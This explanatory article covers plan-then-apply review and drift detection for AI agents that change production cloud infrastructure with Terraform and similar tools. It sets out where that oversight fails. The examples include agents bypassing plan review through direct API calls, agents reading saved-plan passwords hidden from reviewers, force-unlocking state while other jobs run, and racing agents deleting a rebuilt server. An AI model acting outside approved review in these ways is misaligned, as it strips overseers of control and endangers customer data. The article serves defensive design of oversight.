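# Plan-then-apply review and drift detection for AI agents that operate production infrastructure

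## What are a plan, an apply and drift?

In declarative infrastructure, engineers use text files to describe the servers, networks and databases they want, and a tool makes the changes needed to match that description. Before acting, the tool can print a plan, which is a preview of what it will create, change, replace or delete. An apply carries out the plan on the live system. Drift is any difference between the live system and its written description, and it often appears because someone changed the system without editing the files.

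Plans help engineers catch mistakes before they reach production, the live systems that customers depend on. AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, now propose and carry out changes to production too. A common safeguard is to require an approved plan before an agent makes a change, then run a drift alarm, which automatically reports drift. How much control this gives people depends on what each step does and where in the process the agent acts.

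### The files and the state file

The leading tool is Terraform, from the software company HashiCorp. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, place it ahead of rivals such as Pulumi and Amazon's CloudFormation. Take a small online shop on Amazon's cloud, with a network, a web server and a database of orders. In shortened form, its Terraform file looks like this:

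```
resource "aws_subnet" "shop" {
  cidr_block = "10.0.1.0/24"
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  instance_type = "t3.small"
  subnet_id     = aws_subnet.shop.id
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  allocated_storage = 50
}
```

Each block describes one resource, giving its type (`aws_instance` is a virtual server) and a name that the engineer chose. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* explains that engineers write down only the end state, and Terraform works out the steps and their order from how resources depend on each other. The web server's block refers to the network, so Terraform creates the network first. It creates resources through the cloud provider's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that programs use to control the provider's services.

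Terraform also keeps a state file, which lists the live resources it manages and their last recorded settings. The file links `aws_instance.web` to a specific machine by an identifier such as i-abcd1234. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and relied on labels attached to the live resources, but this failed because some resources and some clouds don't support labels.

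The state file is also why deleting a block of code can delete a database. If an engineer removes the `orders` block, the database is still listed in the state file but no longer described in the code, so Terraform plans to destroy it. If the engineer instead renames the block to `shop_orders`, Terraform plans to destroy the database and create a new one, unless the engineer also adds a block declaring the move. Scalr's *How to Review AI-Generated Terraform Code*, a guide from a vendor of Terraform automation, lists such renames among the riskiest patterns in code that agents write.

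### The plan and the apply

Suppose a sale is coming and an engineer wants a second web server and more disk space for the database. The engineer adds a block named `web_2`, changes the storage from 50 to 100 gigabytes and runs `terraform plan`. As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out, Terraform reads the current settings of the live resources, compares the files with that refreshed record, and proposes the actions that should make the live system match the files. Again in shortened form:

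```
  ~ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ allocated_storage = 50 -> 100
    }

  + resource "aws_instance" "web_2" {
      + instance_type = "t3.small"
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

In a plan, a plus sign marks a resource that Terraform will create, and a tilde marks one that it will change in place. Planning doesn't change anything in the shop. The command `terraform apply` shows a plan and continues only if the user types "yes". Terraform then makes the API calls, running independent actions in parallel, and writes the results into the state file. To undo an apply, an engineer can restore the older configuration files and apply those. This would remove the second web server, but it would not recover the orders in a deleted database.

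### Drift and reconciliation

During the sale the first web server slows down, so the engineer on call opens Amazon's web console and moves it from the small machine type to a large one. The shop recovers, but nobody edits the file, so it no longer matches the server. This mismatch is drift, and removing it is called reconciliation. The team can either shrink the server again or correct the file. The table tracks the server's recorded and actual size.

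| Moment | Files | State file | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the apply | small | small | small |
| After the manual edit | small | small | large |
| If Terraform updates only its record | small | large | large |
| If the team restores what the files describe | small | small | small |
| If the team accepts the manual edit | large | large | large |

Until someone corrects the file, the next ordinary plan will include changing the large server back to a small one, no matter who runs the plan or why. If nothing else has been edited, the plan will end with "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". Anyone who approves it will remove the capacity that rescued the shop.

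HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* defines drift more narrowly, as a mismatch between the live system and the state file. By that definition, the table's third row contains no drift. The wider definition is more useful for oversight, because people reviewed the files, which still describe a small server. The tutorial's exercise shows that a manual edit can combine wanted and unwanted changes. The learner creates a server whose firewall settings allow remote login, then uses Amazon's command line to replace those settings. This opens a web port but cuts off remote login. Terraform reports that objects "have changed outside of Terraform", and the learner adds the new settings to the files, then runs an apply that restores the old settings alongside them.

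Engineers often have good reasons to change infrastructure by hand instead of through the files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) describes emergency repairs and experiments in which clicking a button is far quicker than writing and deploying code for every trial. Drift appears when nobody copies the change back into the files. It can also arise without any manual edit. In one example from *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), a silent fault at the cloud provider leaves a new server without its intended firewall settings while Terraform reports success.

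### Who does what, and where an agent can stand

A team usually divides the work among an author, a reviewer and a pipeline, which is a system that runs fixed jobs automatically. The author edits a copy of the files and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the shared version. The pipeline makes a plan and posts it alongside the pull request. The reviewer reads both and checks whether the plan does what the author intended and whether this is a good time to apply it. Some organisations also send changes to a change advisory board (CAB), a group outside the delivery team that approves or refuses them.

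After the merge, the pipeline makes a final plan, and HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* tells teams to review it too. The final plan can differ from the earlier one if other edits merged first or someone changed the live system by hand. Once a person approves it, the pipeline applies the change through the provider's API. Some teams repeat this process a few times a week, others many times a day.

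An agent can fill any of these roles. If it only writes the files, the later steps can stay the same. HashiCorp's Terraform MCP server lets agents do more. It connects AI models to Terraform through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to outside tools. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP Server* says the server can help generate configuration, create and delete workspaces (a workspace holds one set of managed resources and its state), and manage runs, which are the plans and applies themselves. Scheuerer (2026), writing for the vendor StackGuardian, notes that destructive operations are disabled until someone sets a flag. With the flag set, the same agent could write a change, plan it and apply it.

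Agents can also do part of the approver's job. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* acknowledges that plan output can be hard to interpret and presents AI assistance as a way to understand changes before approval. A reviewer who reads only the assistant's summary has left some of the judgment to the assistant, and Scalr warns that a summary can omit the one attribute that makes a replacement dangerous. Scalr's guide recommends separate identities for the agent that wrote the change, the automation that checked it and the human who approves it. It also recommends giving the agent credentials that let it plan but not apply.

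An agent can also bypass the plan-then-apply process entirely. Yang and colleagues describe four ways to change a cloud: program libraries, a command line, tools such as Terraform, and the provider's web portal. All four call the same provider API, so an agent with cloud credentials doesn't technically need a plan. The team built a prototype agent for each method using models that are now old, and the command-line agent could usually create a server in a single step.

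Direct calls also undermine plans that other people or agents are making. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual server. One means to delete it permanently, and the other means to delete and rebuild it. If the rebuilding agent acts first, the other finds the server already gone, retries, and deletes the rebuilt one. Each agent's plan is sensible on its own, but the outcome depends on retry timing. Terraform would not prevent this because it has no view of changes from other workflows.

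### Five conditions for meaningful oversight

A person's name on an approval proves little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes "largely formal" when the reviewer lacks usable evidence, time to assess it, authority, or a means of changing the outcome. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly hold that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to step in and the power to do it. Poor design, they warn, can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it. For a review built on plans and applies, these demands come down to five conditions:

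- Coverage: every change passes through the review. It fails when an agent resizes the shop's database with a direct API call and no plan ever exists.
- Accuracy: the preview matches what will happen. It fails when the plan shows a one-line update to the database and the provider takes the database offline to make it.
- Understanding: the reviewer can tell a harmful change from a harmless one. It fails when a reviewer takes the renaming of the `orders` block for tidying and passes over the planned deletion.
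- Correspondence: the apply carries out what the reviewer approved. It fails when someone edits the live system after the approval and the pipeline applies a fresh plan that nobody has read.
- Timeliness: people can still stop or undo the change. It fails when an agent deletes the database in seconds and the drift alarm arrives the next morning.

Agents make it especially hard for reviewers to understand what they are approving. An agent often describes its intentions in ordinary prose, and a person who approves "add a server and enlarge the disk" has not reviewed a Terraform plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. Reviewing a detailed plan is also demanding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says the approver must judge each decision as an expert in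 the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep in mind the agent's goals and earlier actions. Timely review is harder too, because agents can act faster than people can follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help if an action is irreversible.

A drift alarm partly makes up for gaps in coverage, because it can reveal a change that bypassed review. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* explains that this works only for resources that Terraform manages. If an agent creates a new server through a direct call, the server appears in neither the configuration files nor the state file, so Terraform has no record to compare it with.

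### How Article 14 of the EU AI Act compares

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, guard against over-reliance on its output, and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state".

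Most of this list concerns understanding, but mainly of the AI system, while a plan reviewer has to understand the infrastructure that the agent is about to change. The powers to reverse and halt correspond to timeliness. Coverage, accuracy and correspondence have no direct counterpart and would have to be read into the general requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

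Most infrastructure agents will probably fall outside the article. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples for draft guidelines, treats an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but excludes systems that improve the service quality and operations of digital infrastructure. Similarly, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a system intended solely for automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function. An agent that resizes the shop's servers fits that description. The requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, start to apply on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026).

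## What does a plan show, and what does it leave out?

A plan is a prediction, and parts of it can be blank or wrong. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a guide for developers who extend Terraform, describes planning as predicting the "approximate effect" of an apply. How much a reviewer can rely on each part of a plan depends on where that part comes from.

### How Terraform computes a plan

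Terraform's core program contains no information about particular clouds. It relies on plugins, usually one per cloud, which translate its requests into API calls. The core program and the plugins build a plan in five steps:

1. Terraform reads the configuration files and the state file, and matches each block to its live resource.
2. It refreshes its record of the live system by having the plugin ask the cloud for each resource's current settings. HashiCorp describes this as a best effort. Some clouds accept certain settings but never return them, and an old plugin may not ask about a new feature.
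3. It builds a dependency graph, a map of which resources rely on which others. According to HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph*, this includes every resource in the files, plus "orphans" that remain in the state file but no longer have a block.
4. It compares the files with the refreshed record. The plugin returns a planned version of each resource, and marks as unknown any value it cannot predict.
5. It picks an action for each resource. HashiCorp's *Planning Behaviors* gives the defaults: create a resource that has a block but no entry in the state file, delete one that has an entry but no block, and update one whose settings differ. If the plugin reports that the cloud cannot make a change in place, Terraform turns the update into a replacement, which is a deletion plus a creation.

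As an exception to the comparison in the fourth step, Terraform keeps the live value of a setting if the files give none and the cloud provider can choose it. Suppose the shop's files don't specify how long Amazon keeps database backups, and someone shortens that period by hand. The next plan keeps the shorter period and proposes no change.

After an apply, the plugin must return any values the plan printed unchanged. If it doesn't, Terraform raises an error, although HashiCorp exempts plugins built on its original development kit from some of these errors. The error also can't prevent the change, because the plugin has already made it.

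Whoever runs the plan can also make it less accurate. Using `-refresh=false` skips the second step to save time, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. Using `-target` restricts planning to chosen resources and the things they depend on, so the plan omits pending deletions of other resources. A reviewer of an agent's plan therefore needs to see the command as well as the output.

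### Why one edited line can replace a database

Suppose a manager asks an agent to improve the shop's security, and the agent adds one line, `storage_encrypted = true`, to the `orders` block. Encrypting customer data is a sensible aim. But AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance* explains that engineers can turn on encryption only when they create a database in RDS, Amazon's managed database service. The plugin therefore marks the setting as one that requires replacement. In shortened form, the plan looks like this:

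```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ endpoint          = "orders.example" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The mark `-/+` means that Terraform will delete the old database and then create a new one, as it does by default. The new database will be encrypted and empty. The plan contains no information about the orders stored in the old database, and its last line would be the same if the agent had added one web server and removed another.

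Whether anyone can recover the orders depends on other settings. HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances* notes that setting `skip_final_snapshot` to true disables the final backup, and an unchanged setting might not stand out in a plan. Amazon's automatic backups may be deleted too. When Amazon's CloudFormation replaces a database, it deletes all automated snapshots and keeps only manual ones, according to AWS's *class CfnDBInstance (construct)*.

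In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user on HashiCorp's forum describes this problem with a running database. After the user added the same line, Terraform planned to destroy the database, "which is what I definitely do not want", the user wrote. A protective setting in the file stopped the plan with an error. Another forum user replied that the plugin's code recreates the database whenever that attribute changes.

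Replacement is sometimes deliberate. *Convert an unencrypted AWS RDS instance into an encrypted one* (2026), a playbook for engineers on the British government website GOV.UK, describes one such case. Engineers take the application offline, copy the database into an encrypted snapshot, and have Terraform rebuild the database from that copy, with one to two hours of downtime. The plan for this procedure also shows Terraform destroying and recreating the database. The main sign that the data will survive is an extra line, `snapshot_identifier`, which names the copy to restore. A reviewer who rejects every replacement would block this safe change, while one who has learned that encryption always causes a replacement might approve the agent's version.

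An edit to one part of the configuration can also trigger the replacement of a resource in another. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* describes a `replace_triggered_by` setting that makes Terraform replace one resource when another changes. In a forum thread titled *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user reports that a minor change unrelated to the database produced a plan to recreate it. The only clue was that encryption would change from false to true. The file had always specified encryption, but the team had created the database from an unencrypted snapshot.

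### What the preview cannot show

Some values don't exist until the apply. When the engineer adds `web_2`, Amazon hasn't yet assigned it a network address. If a firewall rule lets that address reach the database, the plan shows "(known after apply)" in place of the address. Once Terraform has created the server, it plans the rule again with the address filled in, and no person reviews this second plan. HashiCorp requires known values to stay the same between the two plans but lets an unknown value become anything of the right type. This is usually harmless for a new server's address, but it matters more when the unknown value determines who has access.

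Terraform hides other values on purpose. If an agent changes the database password, the plan prints "(sensitive value)", so the reviewer can see that the password will change but not whether the new one is weak or mistyped. However, a team can save a plan to a file and apply it later, and HashiCorp warns that this file holds sensitive values in clear text. An agent with access to saved plans may therefore be able to read passwords that its human reviewer cannot.

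A plan also doesn't show what scripts will do, which is a larger gap. An engineer or agent can give a resource a provisioner, which makes Terraform run a script when it creates or destroys that resource. If the block for `web_2` includes a provisioner that runs `migrate-orders.sh`, the plan shows one new web server. The reviewer has to open the script to learn that it rewrites the table of orders. Terraform also has older commands that work outside the plan-and-apply process, and HashiCorp acknowledges that most of them offer no preview.

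A plan can also look fine but fail when applied because the cloud provider refuses a request. Suppose the shop's Amazon account has reached its limit on virtual servers when the sale begins. The plan still reads "1 to add, 1 to change", but Amazon enlarges the database and rejects the second server, leaving the team with half of the approved change. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Terraform has no built-in rollback, so a failed apply can leave partly created resources that someone has to clean up by hand.

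A plan can also mislead when the state file is missing or incomplete. Terraform plans to create any resource that has a configuration block but no entry in the state file, even if the resource has been running for years. If an agent works from a new computer without the shop's state file, the plan reads "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". Applying it would create a duplicate shop with a second, empty database, though the plan looks safe because it lists no changes or deletions. The DataTalks.Club deletion, described in a later section, also began with a missing state file.

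Finally, a plan lists changes to settings but doesn't show how applying them will affect traffic or data. *Custom create-before-destroy strategy*, a post by sveniu on HashiCorp's forum, describes a network access rule that Terraform can change only by deleting and recreating it. Traffic may stop briefly between the two steps, and Terraform can't create the new rule first because two rules cannot have the same number. Pulumi (2026), whose tool can manage the same Amazon databases, warns that applying a database change immediately can cause brief downtime while the server reboots. The plan marks the change with a tilde whether or not it will interrupt service.

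### How other preview tools compare

Other declarative tools have previews with different blind spots. CloudFormation's preview is called a change set, and Microsoft's Azure cloud has a what-if operation. Pulumi, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, has a preview command. Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs across many machines, has a server-side dry run that checks a request without saving it.

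| Preview | What it compares or checks | Example of a gap | Example of a false difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | Files against a refreshed record of the live system | Scripts attached to resources | A database setting that can never take effect |
| CloudFormation change set | New template against the last deployed template | Drift, unless the user chooses the newer drift-aware kind | A default value that someone has now written out |
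| Pulumi preview | Program against Pulumi's own state, with a refresh on request | Drift, if nobody asks for a refresh | A change waiting for a maintenance window |
| Azure what-if | Template against live resources | Values that Azure works out only during deployment | Defaults set by Azure, shown as deletions |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The request against the cluster's own validation rules | Whether the program will find a machine to run on and start | Generated identifiers that differ in the real run |

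A preview can show an upgrade when the real change is a downgrade, depending on what it compares. Suppose the shop used CloudFormation, and the engineer on call had moved the web server from small to large by hand. Someone then edits the template from small to medium. An ordinary change set compares only the old and new templates, so the reviewer sees an upgrade, but executing it shrinks the live server from large to medium. Terraform would have shown the real change because it refreshes its record of the live resources first. AWS addressed this problem in November 2025 with drift-aware change sets, which compare the new template, the last deployed template and the live resources (AWS, 2025).

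CloudFormation also has unknown values, and it labels a change "Dynamic" when it can determine the value only after execution. In AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks*, one resource refers to another that CloudFormation may or may not replace, so the change set can't show whether the reference will change. The label "modify" can also cover changes that interrupt or replace the resource, according to AWS's *View a change set for a CloudFormation stack*.

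CloudFormation now checks more of the limits imposed by the cloud than a basic Terraform plan does. AWS (2025) introduced three automatic checks for change sets, which look for invalid settings, name conflicts, and attempts to delete storage buckets that still contain files. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now describes six, including one for account limits. That check would catch the shop's missing server quota, but it only produces a warning, so the user can still execute the change set. The checks also don't support many resource types, including DNS records, which direct visitors to a website. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* cautions that an update can still fail because of service-specific constraints or custom code that runs during deployment.

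False differences also make previews harder to read. Amazon can hold a database change until the next maintenance window, and until then Pulumi may report the change again as though nobody had applied it. A more alarming case is *I'm creating a RDS mysql instance from a snapshot*, in which a Pulumi user requested an encrypted copy of an unencrypted database. Amazon ignored the encryption request without giving an error, so Pulumi proposed to replace the database on every run. In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a forum thread from around 2019, a new template explicitly set encryption to its default value, "false". CloudFormation treated this as a change that required replacement and blocked an unrelated update.

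In the last two cases, the difference in settings was false or pointless, but the replacement could still have happened if someone had approved it, so a reviewer cannot safely learn to ignore such lines.

### What happens to infrastructure code that models write

Researchers have measured how often code written by AI models passes three increasingly strict checks: `terraform validate`, which tests the files for consistency without contacting the cloud, then planning, then deployment. A configuration can pass all three and still not be what the user asked for.

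The most recent large comparison is by Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*. They had seven models write Terraform code for 17 scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks on Amazon's cloud. Varying the prompts and repeating each one gave 510 configurations per model. The table shows the results for the three commercial models and the strongest of the four open ones.

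| Model | Configurations written | Passed validation | Also produced a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 510 | 410 (80%) | 363 (71%) |
| WizardCoder 33B | 510 | 397 (78%) | 324 (64%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 510 | 435 (85%) | 318 (62%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 510 | 401 (79%) | 303 (59%) |

Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 planning failures occurred because the code declared a variable, such as a name or a region, without giving it a value. In ordinary work, an engineer or a pipeline would often supply that value, so the last column shouldn't be read as a ranking of skill. Adding an example configuration to the prompt made the problem worse, because the example declared variables and the models did the same. GPT-5.4's successful plans fell from 185 to 133 out of 255. The experiment stopped at the plan, so it doesn't show how many of these configurations would have deployed.

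Zhang and colleagues did deploy what the models wrote. They chose CloudFormation because it can remove everything a test creates, and they ran 153 tasks in an otherwise empty Amazon account. The six models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. The share of templates that deployed on the first attempt ranged from 20.8% (o3-mini) to 30.2% (Claude 3.5). Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed on deployment. The most common error was again a missing value, often for a network or an access key that the model seemed to treat as already existing.

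Most of these failures were repairable. When Zhang and colleagues returned the error messages to the models, Claude 3.5 produced a deployable template within 15 attempts on 95.5% of the tasks. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) also found that feedback helps. It tested a team of specialised agents on IaC-Eval, a set of 458 Terraform tasks published in 2024. GPT-5 scored 54.9 when it could look up reference material, and 74.0 as part of a team that used Terraform plans, policy checks and trial deployments. Removing the deployment feedback lowered the team's score to 56.9.

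An agent can use deployment errors to correct a template, but a template that deploys and does the wrong thing produces no error. Zhang and colleagues had a cloud engineer list the required resources and settings for 51 of their tasks, then compared each model's final template with the list. On average, 58.8% of the templates contained all the required resources, but only 25.2% also had all the required settings. The best model, Claude 3.7, reached 31.4%. The models are old, the sample is small, and comparison with a strict list can count a reasonable alternative as wrong, so a current agent would probably misunderstand its user less often than these figures suggest.

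Later work still found a gap between code that passes technical checks and code that meets the request. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) also used IaC-Eval, with an emulator in place of Amazon's cloud. The starting success rate was 27.1%. Giving the model structured information about Terraform's resources raised the technical pass rate to 75.3%, but overall success, which also required meeting the user's intent, reached only 62.6%. The paper also reports that only 59% of the benchmark's reference solutions had completed a plan, so scores from the original version should be read with some caution.

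In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model to read the code of three applications and write the files needed to run each one as a group of connected services. All three applications worked, one of them after a version update. But the model consistently left out the network barriers between services and the limits on which ports outsiders could reach. It had no reliable way to infer from the application code that the developers wanted them.

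### Which of these failures a reviewer could see

Applied to Terraform, these failures would look very different to the person reading the plan.

| Failure | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|
| A variable has no value, or two resources depend on each other | An error and no plan |
| The code names an outdated machine image, or the account has reached a limit | A plan that looks normal, followed by a failed apply |
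| A setting has a valid but unwanted value | A line that looks wrong only beside the original request |
| A firewall rule or backup is missing | No line at all |
| An edit forces a replacement | A `-/+` mark and the words "forces replacement" |

Terraform catches the first kind automatically. A reviewer will rarely catch the second, but it becomes obvious when the apply fails. Human review matters most for unwanted values and missing resources, because every automatic step can succeed despite them. To find them, the reviewer needs the user's request as well as the plan, to work out what should be there. If the agent also wrote the summary of the request, the summary and the plan may contain the same misunderstanding.

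Forced replacement is the most visible failure in the table, but these studies provide almost no evidence of how often agents cause it. In their tasks, a model builds something new, so a correct plan contains only additions. An agent maintaining the shop edits a system that already holds customers' orders, and a reasonable-looking change to one line can delete those orders.

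## Is the change that was approved the change that is applied?

Suppose the reviewer spots the forced replacement, the agent removes the encryption line, and the reviewer approves a harmless new plan. This approval protects the shop only if Terraform applies the plan the reviewer read. Some pipelines save the approved plan and apply it, while others compute a new plan when the apply begins. The reviewer may not know which kind of pipeline the team uses.

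### Saved plans and fresh plans

The pipeline runs `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, which saves the plan to a file. After the approval, it runs `terraform apply tfplan`. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform then performs the operations in the file without asking for confirmation, because it treats passing the file as the approval.

If the pipeline runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan file, Terraform makes a new plan and waits for someone to type "yes". Pipelines often add `-auto-approve`, which skips that prompt, so Terraform applies whatever the new plan contains. According to HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*, the plan posted beside a pull request is only for code review and is then discarded.

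The changes applied can differ greatly from the changes approved. In *Spacelift should only apply the changes in the planning*, a user of Spacelift, a commercial service that runs Terraform, describes a plan that listed 0 resources to add, 3 to change and 0 to destroy. While the plan awaited confirmation, the team ran its infrastructure tool outside Spacelift, which the user thought might have altered the state file. When the user confirmed the plan, the apply listed 1 to add, 4 to change and 8 to destroy.

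People also make this mistake by hand. In *Issues with Terraform State Management*, apparentlymart describes colleagues who saved a plan and then ran `terraform apply` without naming the file. This seemed to work until a fresh plan differed from the saved one. It was worse when they had used `-target` to plan a change to one resource, because the apply then covered the whole configuration.

Saving the plan fixes this, but the pipeline still has to apply the right file in the right place. HashiCorp warns that if several plans are waiting, the approval has to identify which one to apply. Terraform can't detect whether the credentials used for planning and for applying belong to the same cloud account. Scalr advises giving an agent credentials that can only plan, and teams that do this have to check for themselves that both sets of credentials belong to the same account. Otherwise a reviewer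 could approve a plan for the test shop and the pipeline could apply it to the real one.

### How Terraform rejects a stale plan

A saved plan can go out of date before it is applied. Terraform checks for this by comparing two values, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Each state file has a lineage (an identifier Terraform chooses when it first creates the file) and a serial (a number that increases each time Terraform writes a new version). A saved plan contains the lineage and serial of the state file it started from. When applying the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state file and stops unless both values match exactly.

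Suppose the shop's state file has serial 41 when the reviewer approves an agent's plan. A colleague then applies a firewall change, which raises the serial to 42. When the pipeline tries to apply the agent's plan, Terraform prints "Saved plan is stale" and changes nothing.

Early versions of Terraform did not compare serials. apparentlymart proposed this check after finding that an engineer could apply an old plan file twice, and that this sometimes created duplicate resources.

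Terraform's stale-plan check often rejects plans that are still sound. A forum reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* notes that a command that edits only the state file makes a plan stale even though the live system is unchanged. In the *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* thread, a user describes running two workflows at once on a shared configuration. Terraform rejected the second workflow's plan even though the first apply had no changes to make.

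A plan can also stay valid for a long time if nothing changes the state file. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, discards a saved plan when another run changes the state. Otherwise, it may keep an unconfirmed plan for a few weeks before discarding it, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

### What a state lock prevents

Terraform also locks the state file during any operation that could write to it. HashiCorp's *State Locking* says that this keeps other users from taking the lock and possibly corrupting the file, and that Terraform stops if it can't get the lock. But some storage systems don't support locking, and `-lock=false` turns it off. `force-unlock` removes a lock that a crashed job has left behind. If an agent uses it while another job is still running, both can write at once.

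Terraform's lock lasts only as long as the operation, so the state file can change while a plan waits for approval. To prevent this, Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform from pull requests, adds its own lock and holds it from the plan until the merge. Atlantis' *FAQ* explains that this lock prevents two pull requests from changing the same infrastructure, while Terraform's prevents two simultaneous applies.

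The longer lock can block an emergency change. In Atlantis' *Terraform and the Dangers of Applying Locally*, Alice's pull request holds the lock when Bob needs to make an urgent change, so Atlantis rejects Bob's request. If Bob then runs Terraform on a personal computer, the change goes through. Terraform still rejects Alice's saved plan, because the state's serial number has changed.

### Why a manual edit gets past both

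Bob's change was visible because it went through Terraform. Suppose instead that the on-call engineer again makes the web server large in Amazon's web console, this time after the reviewer has approved a saved plan to move it from small to medium. The console doesn't take Terraform's lock or write to the state file, so the serial is still 41. mazino2d notes in *Terraform Workflow* that applying a saved plan involves no refresh, so Terraform sends the approved instruction without checking the server's new size and shrinks it from large to medium.

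A fresh plan would include the manual edit, but that helps only if somebody reads the plan. The table compares the two methods, assuming the pipeline applies a fresh plan automatically.

| What happens after the approval | Saved plan | Fresh plan |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague applies another change | Terraform rejects the plan | Terraform applies a new plan that nobody has read |
| Someone removes the database's entry from the state file | Terraform rejects the plan | Terraform tries to create a second database |
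| Someone resizes the server in the web console | Terraform applies the plan anyway | Terraform overrides the manual edit |
| A colleague merges another edit but doesn't apply it | Terraform applies only the approved edit | Terraform applies both edits |

The saved plan does better in the last row because, as HashiCorp explains, the plan file contains a full copy of the configuration. Terraform is therefore limited to the changes the reviewer saw, apart from any values the plan marked as unknown. A saved plan doesn't ensure that the live system is still as the reviewer assumed.

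### How an outdated plan took down DynamoDB

A large outage in October 2025 shows what can happen when a program applies an outdated plan. DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other cloud services rely on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses. In the Northern Virginia region, the DNS record for DynamoDB's main address became empty, so nothing could make new connections to the service through that address.

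AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that maintained these records. A DNS Planner regularly wrote plans listing which machines should receive traffic and how much each should get. DNS Enactors applied the plans through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that one could keep working if another failed.

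Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave further details in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. With plan numbers added for illustration, the failure went like this:

1. The first Enactor picked up plan 110, checked that it was newer than the plan already in place, and began updating DynamoDB's addresses one by one.
2. Each address had a lock that only one Enactor could hold. The first Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited longer between attempts. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans.
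3. A second Enactor applied plan 145 to every address and started a clean-up, which deleted plans much older than 145.
4. The first Enactor finally got the lock and applied plan 110 to the main regional address, overwriting plan 145. It didn't repeat its check from the first step.
5. The clean-up deleted plan 110. Because the main address now depended on that plan, all its IP addresses disappeared.

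The locks worked as intended, ensuring that only one Enactor wrote at a time, but they didn't ensure that its plan was current. Howard's team had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, and thought this was safe because another update would soon follow. They hadn't expected the older plan to be so old that the clean-up would delete it.

The next update should have repaired the address, but a safety feature prevented it. Whenever an Enactor changed the live plan, it also updated a rollback record to point to the previous plan, so that engineers could restore it quickly. This time the previous plan no longer existed, and the code couldn't handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing. Both changes were part of a single transaction, so if one failed, both did. As a result, every Enactor's update failed, even those with good plans. Engineers had to repair the record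 by hand, and many of their repair tools also relied on the Enactors.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record were all meant to make the system more reliable. After the outage, Howard's team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the states a system can reach, and found that the original design didn't have the flaw; later code changes had introduced it. A reviewer could therefore have been right to approve the design, and the program running years later would still have had the flaw.

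The timeline below uses Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 pm | The regional address loses all its IP addresses |
| 20 October, 12:38 am | Engineers trace the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records |
| 1:15 am | Temporary repairs let some internal services connect again |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 2:40 am | The last outdated DNS answers expire, and customers can connect |
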